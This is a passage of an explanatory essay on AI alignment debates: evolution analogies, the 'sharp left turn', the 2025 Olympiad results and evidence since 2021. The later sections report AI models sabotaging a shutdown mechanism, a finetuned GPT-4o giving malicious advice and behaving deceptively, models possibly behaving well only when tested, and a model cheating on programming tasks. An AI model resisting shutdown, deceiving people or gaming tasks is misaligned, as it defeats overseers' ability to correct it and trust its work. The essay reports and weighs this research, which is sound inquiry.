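Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the claim that animals lose what they learn. Animals pass things on by teaching and imitation, through chemical signals before birth, and by altering their surroundings, as beavers do with dams. In parts of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another monkey make the same one, which suggests substantial machinery for imitation. Kulveit asked why animals had not already evolved to pass on more knowledge if doing so was such an easy gain.

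He suggested that something else may have changed first and made learning from others more worthwhile. Or culture may have taken off when ideas began to spread to more than one new brain on average, which started a second evolutionary process much faster than the genetic one. In a hypothetical example, ancestral humans can already copy each other well, but nothing happens until one of them stumbles on a particular 128-bit string that works as a magic spell. Such a world is more prone to sudden jumps than the one Pope describes.

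A commenter replied that the ways animals pass on knowledge are far weaker than speech. Imitation shows how to do something but not why it works, and animals don't steadily improve on the knowledge they inherit. This reply supports much of the first step in Pope's argument, but not his certainty about the cause. Kulveit was skeptical of drawing strong conclusions from evolution in either direction.

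Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to discarding the comparison. He argued that Pope's standard would require people to reject nearly every argument from a past case once they understood the mechanism behind it. He imagined that civilization had grown slowly over millions of years and that humans consciously pursued genetic fitness. Everyone would find that reassuring about AI, he argued, so what did happen should count as some evidence for concern.

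Pope answered with probabilities. Let *G* be the hypothesis that powerful learning processes tend to produce sharp jumps in general. Seeing the human jump multiplies the odds of *G* by

P(jump | *G*) / P(jump | not *G*).

Soares's argument depends on the probability of the jump without *G* being near 0. Pope put the probability near 1 with or without *G*, because he thought evolution's peculiar waste would have led to a jump anyway. In that case, the jump doesn't change the odds of *G*. Pope thought the slow world that Mowshowitz imagined was close to impossible. Mowshowitz agreed that if the jump was bound to happen, it would be better to discuss the mechanisms directly.

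The formula also shows how much the dispute over culture matters. Someone who thinks the jump had a 70 percent chance of happening without *G*, and was nearly certain with it, should multiply the odds of *G* by about 1.4. The jump is then some evidence for *G*, though weak, and Kulveit's objections give a reason not to go as far as Pope's figure.

Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to teach much about it, but thought Pope had explained only part of how knowledge grows. Pope's account covers the first of three ingredients in Byrnes's description of science, generating ideas and passing them on. It leaves out selecting the ideas that hold up and building on them. Language models take in human writing at an enormous rate, so on Pope's account they already have what set humans apart. Byrnes replied that an AI with all three ingredients could go arbitrarily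 far beyond what people know, and that the step to such an AI might still lie ahead.

Byrnes's example was a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data, because they can judge whether an idea is coherent and they get better at this with practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero also improved without human data, but it relied on a chess simulator to determine who had won. No such simulator exists for economics or military strategy. Byrnes thought in 2025 that publicly available models did not select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. A person who notices a mistake can drop the belief permanently, whereas a model kept the correction only until the session ended unless developers retrained it. He expected the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

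Everyone in this exchange accepts that a brain can learn rocketry without its ancestors having been selected for it. MIRI is therefore right that skills can go far beyond what shaped the learner. It is much less certain that the human jump in ability came from a simple core inside each brain, because Pope's account explains the same jump by ordinary improvements in brains plus culture. One commenter saw a coincidence in this, since general reasoning and the ability to support culture seem to have appeared in humans at about the same time. The fossil record doesn't show which of the two caused the jump, and there is no second species to compare.

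### Whether humans strayed from the goal

Pope also rejected the lesson about goals. Soares treats modern humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and that now behaves differently in another. Pope argued that a brain learns throughout its life, from pleasure, pain and failed predictions, and that every child starts again. Ancient and modern people are therefore separate systems that learned from different experiences, not one system that changed its behavior when its surroundings changed. The brain's own rewards also don't refer to genetic fitness, so unsurprisingly people don't pursue it. Mowshowitz was not reassured, because this implies that a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its training, and developers keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods.

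In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) disputed the premise that evolution had a goal. On his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait, and the favored traits keep changing. Selection favors thick fur in the cold and thin fur in the heat, and some bacteria benefit from producing a toxin and its antidote only under certain conditions. Selection gave humans a range of drives, including the desire for children, and people still act on them. Sotala gave his post the alternative title "Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties."

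A commenter answered that the favored traits don't change at random. Selection switches from light moths to dark ones because dark moths now survive and reproduce better, so it is reasonable to call survival and reproduction the target. Sotala then agreed with a weak version of the argument, that behavior trained in one setting may have effects in another that differ by some unknown amount. He rejected the strong version, that an AI's behavior will by default become almost unrecognizable. He pointed out that developers, unlike evolution, can train an AI toward one explicit goal from the start.

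The commenter thought the weak version was enough, because an old drive can lead to new behavior. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. An outside observer would have thought humans had suddenly acquired a new drive. Sotala may be right that human drives have hardly changed, but that does not show that human behavior will stay familiar.

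Jacob Cannell in 2023 and Katja Grace in 2024 argued that humans have not strayed very far. As Byrnes summarizes their case, humans haven't gone extinct, most people still want children, and people or their descendants may one day settle the universe. But birth rates in most countries are well below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep the population steady. Byrnes observed that if people explicitly wanted to maximize their genetic fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

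Soares had met similar objections by October 2022. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he complained that people were conflating several claims. The least controversial is that humans don't literally optimize for genetic fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things they value. A stronger claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only the way humans value fitness. A related claim is that niceness is "not particularly canonical", meaning other minds have no special reason to arrive at it.

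A rebuttal, *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, defined a "maximizer" as anything that makes its best attempt at a goal, even through rough proxies. Some people might be fitness maximizers in that sense. The rebuttal's author later marked it as deprecated and admitted being confused about what a maximizer is.

Soares's least controversial claim survives, and so does Sotala's weak version. A process can select strongly for a result without producing a mind that wants that result. How badly this turned out in the human case is a matter of interpretation. Cannell and Grace ask whether the species is still reproducing, while Soares asks whether its members want what evolution selected for. The species can keep reproducing even if its members don't want what evolution selected for. Human birth rates don't show how much harm a partial match would do in AI, which is the decisive question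 there.

### A designer who comes back after 100,000 years

Byrnes tried to keep what was useful in the comparison by replacing evolution with Ev, an invented minor goddess who designs humans from scratch 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food when hungry. She tests groups of them in the Africa of that time, makes some adjustments and finds that they behave as she hoped. Then she leaves them alone until 2025.

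In this story, Ev stands for future AI programmers, and a person's learning over a lifetime stands for an AI's training. The 100,000 years stand for a period in which AIs work things out without people following and approving each step. The story is closer to AI development than evolution is, because someone designs the learning system and can test it before letting it run.

Much of what people do now would surprise Ev. Some care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Others dislike the hunger she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce it. The drive to explore that she gave them now keeps people indoors playing video games. None of this required new drives, because humans kept inventing things that gave them options that had not existed in Ev's tests. Byrnes thought that another 100,000 years would shock her even more, which is his answer to the idea that the human jump was a one-time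 event.

Ev is fictional, so readers can decide for themselves what she wanted and whether she would be unhappy. If people one day replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, for example, she might be delighted or appalled. Byrnes used the story only to argue that a designer who tests carefully can still be surprised, and that some surprises could be bad. That argument does not require settling the dispute over whether humans have stayed aligned with evolution.

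The story fits some kinds of AI better than others. Ev's humans had no idea what genetic fitness was, so she could only give them simple drives and hope that these would lead to fitness. Her humans resemble an AI that learns from a reward formula its programmers wrote. But Pope had argued that current models get their values mostly from their training data, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing has at least been exposed to the ideas its developers care about.

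Unlike Ev, programmers can also watch their AIs at work and intervene, but Byrnes doubted that people would stay so closely involved for long. He also didn't think testing an AI beforehand could give much confidence, because he had seen plenty of human behavior and could look into at least one human mind, yet still had no idea what humanity would be like in the distant future.

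## What AI systems have shown since 2021

When Ngo and Yudkowsky argued in September 2021, GPT-3 was their main example of a language model. Far more capable systems have followed, so we can now compare what each side expected with what happened.

### Forecasts about language models

In their first conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether larger versions of GPT-3 would become AGI. Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers alone" would not be enough. He regarded GPT-3 as a mass of memorized shallow patterns and thought gradient descent had not found deep enough problem-solving patterns while training it.

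Ngo set out his own view in a document on September 25, where he and Yudkowsky argued about it in the margins. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum between memorizing patterns and general intelligence. He argued that a system that memorizes more and more patterns has to start understanding them abstractly and inferring some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world. He admitted his view deserved less credit for fitting GPT-3's success, because he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared.

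Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo about the process but not about how far it would go. Older designs had difficulty with deeper patterns, and he thought GPT-like designs might also stall before they generalized as well as people do.

A few days earlier, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky had disagreed about why GPT-3 was not more useful. Yudkowsky said it had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that is almost worthless economically because it can handle only 99 percent of road situations. Christiano thought a much bigger reason was that GPT-3 was "really dumb". Cotra pointed out that people were starting to automate routine programming with OpenAI's Codex. Yudkowsky granted that something like Codex could matter in many parts of the economy, but doubted that even ten times as many programmers would raise world output much.

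Language models have since become commercially useful for many tasks, above all programming, although they still make mistakes and can't do everything a programmer does. Christiano was closer to the truth about their economic usefulness, but a system can be useful long before it has whatever Yudkowsky meant by depth.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which secondary school students attempt six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky each estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his probability as under 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as over 16 percent. Christiano also gave a probability of under 4 percent that an AI would solve the hardest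 problem in any of those contests.

They bet credibility rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would then favor Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI won gold, the observer would favor Christiano by 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so observers could reasonably change their minds by less.

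He stated the terms in July 2025 on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page of the prediction market Manifold. The AI had to exist before the contest and finish each day's problems in the usual time. It could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but incomplete solutions earned nothing. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. Shortly before the contest, traders gave gold a 45 percent chance.

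Google and OpenAI both reached gold that month. Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that each company's model solved the first five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold threshold. Neither solved the sixth and hardest problem. IMO graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medalists mark its solutions. The market paid out for gold, and Christiano confirmed the result.

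Christiano wrote in 2022 that if he lost the bet, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50. But he did not think the bet had much to do with "deep facts about intelligence", since he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. In 2025 he added that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

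Yudkowsky stressed in 2022 that he and Christiano had settled on the Olympiad only after he named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. One was the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the end of the world. Christiano was happy to bet on that, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

The medal may not have been much of an advance. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. If that is right, Yudkowsky won partly because the 2025 problems suited AI.

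How the models did it matters more to the claim of a general core. OpenAI's Alexander Wei credited more computing time for each answer and general-purpose reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Google also trained its model with reinforcement learning and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems.

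In the LessWrong thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), a skeptic replied that specialized systems had already done well on Olympiad problems, so a high score was not a strong sign of general intelligence. A computer can in principle check any proof after someone translates it into a formal language. Gradient descent might therefore have built something like an internal proof checker, which would be little help in fields where answers are harder to check.

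Yudkowsky doubted that scaling alone, by stacking more layers, would produce AGI. The success of these systems doesn't refute him, because the companies also added reinforcement learning and hours of reasoning. But his worry about the GPT design itself looks weaker. The Olympiad model, which Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described as still "a next-word prediction machine", wrote proofs that only a few of the world's best students could match.

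### The Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard thought it "entirely unclear" whether AI would progress from Olympiad problems to modern research. One famous research problem is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

Ngo expected AIs to surpass people at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of science while they were still far from general, and he thought Yudkowsky disagreed. "Eh?" Yudkowsky wrote in the margins of Ngo's document, adding that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends." He was not so fine with an AI that could design nanomachinery to be made in factories built from proteins. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem"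 and said it was no coincidence that only the second could lead to a pivotal act.

An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis would therefore give little reason to prefer Yudkowsky's view or Ngo's, because both allow for one. Yudkowsky had already conceded that a prover might succeed with shallow patterns and a very deep search. To learn whether an AI used anything like a core, researchers would have to know how it found the proof and what else the same system could do without further training.

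The nanomachinery remark is more useful as a test. If an AI designed such machines and remained a narrow tool that people could easily control, Yudkowsky would have been wrong about something important. But he considers engineering such machines "lethally dangerous", though less dangerous than having an AI write AI code or model human psychology in detail.

### Whether mathematical training carries over

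A safer way to look for the core is to train a model in one field and test it in others. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields.

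Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained one model, Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion adjustable numbers, further on mathematics only. One version learned by imitating worked solutions. Another learned by reinforcement, writing its own solutions and being rewarded for correct ones. The reinforced version generalized well to other fields, while imitation often made the model lose general abilities.

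Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars suggests that some skill should carry over from mathematics to other fields, and with reinforcement learning it did. But training by imitation on the same subject matter had the opposite result, so a shared structure between two fields does not guarantee that skill will spread. Huan and colleagues also found that imitation changed the model's internal workings and its writing much more than reinforcement did. Some of the difference may therefore come from damage that reinforcement avoided, rather than from the model learning a deeper way of thinking.

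The model's training data also covered the fields in the study at length. The results support limited transfer between familiar school and office subjects, but they give little information about claim (c), that an AI will master fields in which nobody trained it.

### How good and bad behavior spread

Researchers have run similar experiments on alignment. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant writes insecure code without saying so. The training contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterwards the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. On selected questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

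The researchers called this emergent misalignment and tested what caused it. Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly hand over bad code.

A small amount of narrow training undid much of GPT-4o's good behavior, which supports the part of claim (d) that says alignment is fragile. But MIRI expects alignment to fail because an AI becomes much more capable and starts to reason its way past its training, and GPT-4o did not become more capable here. Its bad behavior also generalized very far, which suggests that character traits can spread as widely as skills do, and that good traits might do so too.

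On LessWrong, one commenter saw the result as an example of what pessimists had long expected, that training generalizes in strange ways nobody can predict. Another answered that the model had turned into something like a cartoon villain, a character familiar from human writing, whereas pessimists had expected something alien and inscrutable. They added that a little training on secure code can reverse the change, and that this training also generalizes strongly. The first commenter replied that fixing one odd result doesn't mean developers can foresee the next one.

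Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (May 2026) reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that good behavior can spread from one task to another. Working with older versions of the company's model Claude, they trained one to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehavior then fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. This was real generalization, because giving advice is a rather different task from acting well under temptation. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

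Training the model directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, improving its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. This resembles Soares's imaginary company OpenMind, whose staff trained good behavior into their AIs case by case and mistook the results for alignment. The study counts against a strong form of claim (d), that good behavior never carries over, but also shows that a good test score can be misleading. None of these models went through a sudden increase in ability between training and testing.

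### What would count as evidence

Soares had already said in 2022 that good answers to moral questions from AIs would not change his mind. He argued by analogy that although chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, an enhanced chimp would be no more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive once it understood genetic fitness. He likewise expected AIs to improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, creating a false sense of security. He wrote that a full superintelligence that had never taken such a turn would convince him, but that this evidence would come too late to be useful.

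One critic on LessWrong wrote in late 2025 that pessimists count it as confirmation when an AI is hard to steer, but say that language models are too stupid to be relevant when somebody finds a simple fix. The example was an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, in which AI models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, reported that the models seemed confused about what their operator wanted. When Nanda's team told them that allowing shutdown was more important than finishing the task, they stopped resisting. Someone who had worked on the original experiment replied that the models sometimes resisted even after many explicit instructions, and that Nanda's explanation did not account for those cases.

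The same critic found a more specific forecast on a page of Arbital, a website for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the articles. According to the page, an AI will by default start looking for ways to avoid shutdown once it knows that it is an AI running on a computer and that shutdown would end its actions. The critic thought that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, clearly knew both, and asked whether anyone expected it to hack Anthropic to avoid retirement.

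Another commenter answered that an AI that understood its situation would also know that such an attempt would fail. Models can often tell when they are in an artificial test, so they might behave well only because they are being tested. This is a sensible objection to any single test. But if resisting shutdown supports the theory and accepting shutdown is compatible with it, behavior can hardly count against the theory, and researchers would need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning.

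Optimists think they already have some evidence for their view. A post from late 2025 argued that models are "really nice and somewhat naive" and that developers can read their written reasoning, which had not revealed plans to take over the world. Readers objected that models they used made up quotations, and that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 percent of the time even when it was told not to. Both the post and the objections can be right, because cheating on tasks is a failure of alignment but does not amount to a plan to seize power.

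In another thread, a pessimist asked why anyone had become more hopeful just because training on human ratings still seemed to work. Many people had expected it to work for years before failing. Someone else replied that Claude 3 Opus behaved as if it cared about human values even in situations far from its training, which was more than some people had predicted in 2022. This person thought the evidence was worth about one bit, the same amount Yudkowsky stood to gain from the Olympiad. That seems fair for people who had expected early models to behave strangely as soon as they faced situations unlike their training, but anyone who had always expected good behavior at this stage should change their mind by less.

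Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the start of open-ended learning without outside help. He holds that this hasn't happened yet, so present models can't show what would follow it. When a commenter pointed to the gradual effect of more computing power, Byrnes replied that language models improve because people keep giving them more data, more layers and new training methods, whereas humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains. The commenter agreed that learning of this kind in AI would be frightening but would be surprised if it came without warning.

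The Olympiad models are some evidence against Byrnes's position. OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said that the company's model tried out different strategies and tested hypotheses, which is close to generating ideas and discarding bad ones. But ideas are easiest to check in mathematics, and the model worked for only a few hours on problems that people had set.

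Part of MIRI's claim can be tested before a sharp left turn happens. In 2021, Christiano suggested measuring how well AIs make further AI progress without human input. He expected that the time an AI would need to improve itself to a very high level would shrink steadily from one system to the next. Cotra understood Yudkowsky to expect this time to drop from infinity to something fairly short. Laboratories can look for such a drop. They can also let AIs work unsupervised for increasingly long periods and check whether their behavior changes.

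A jump would support claim (c), and worse behavior as AIs worked more independently would support claim (d). Good results would be harder to interpret, because MIRI has not said how capable an AI must be before its continued good behavior counts against the theory. Christiano had asked Yudkowsky for that kind of commitment. In 2022, Christiano reported that the two had looked for events Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and had found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days."
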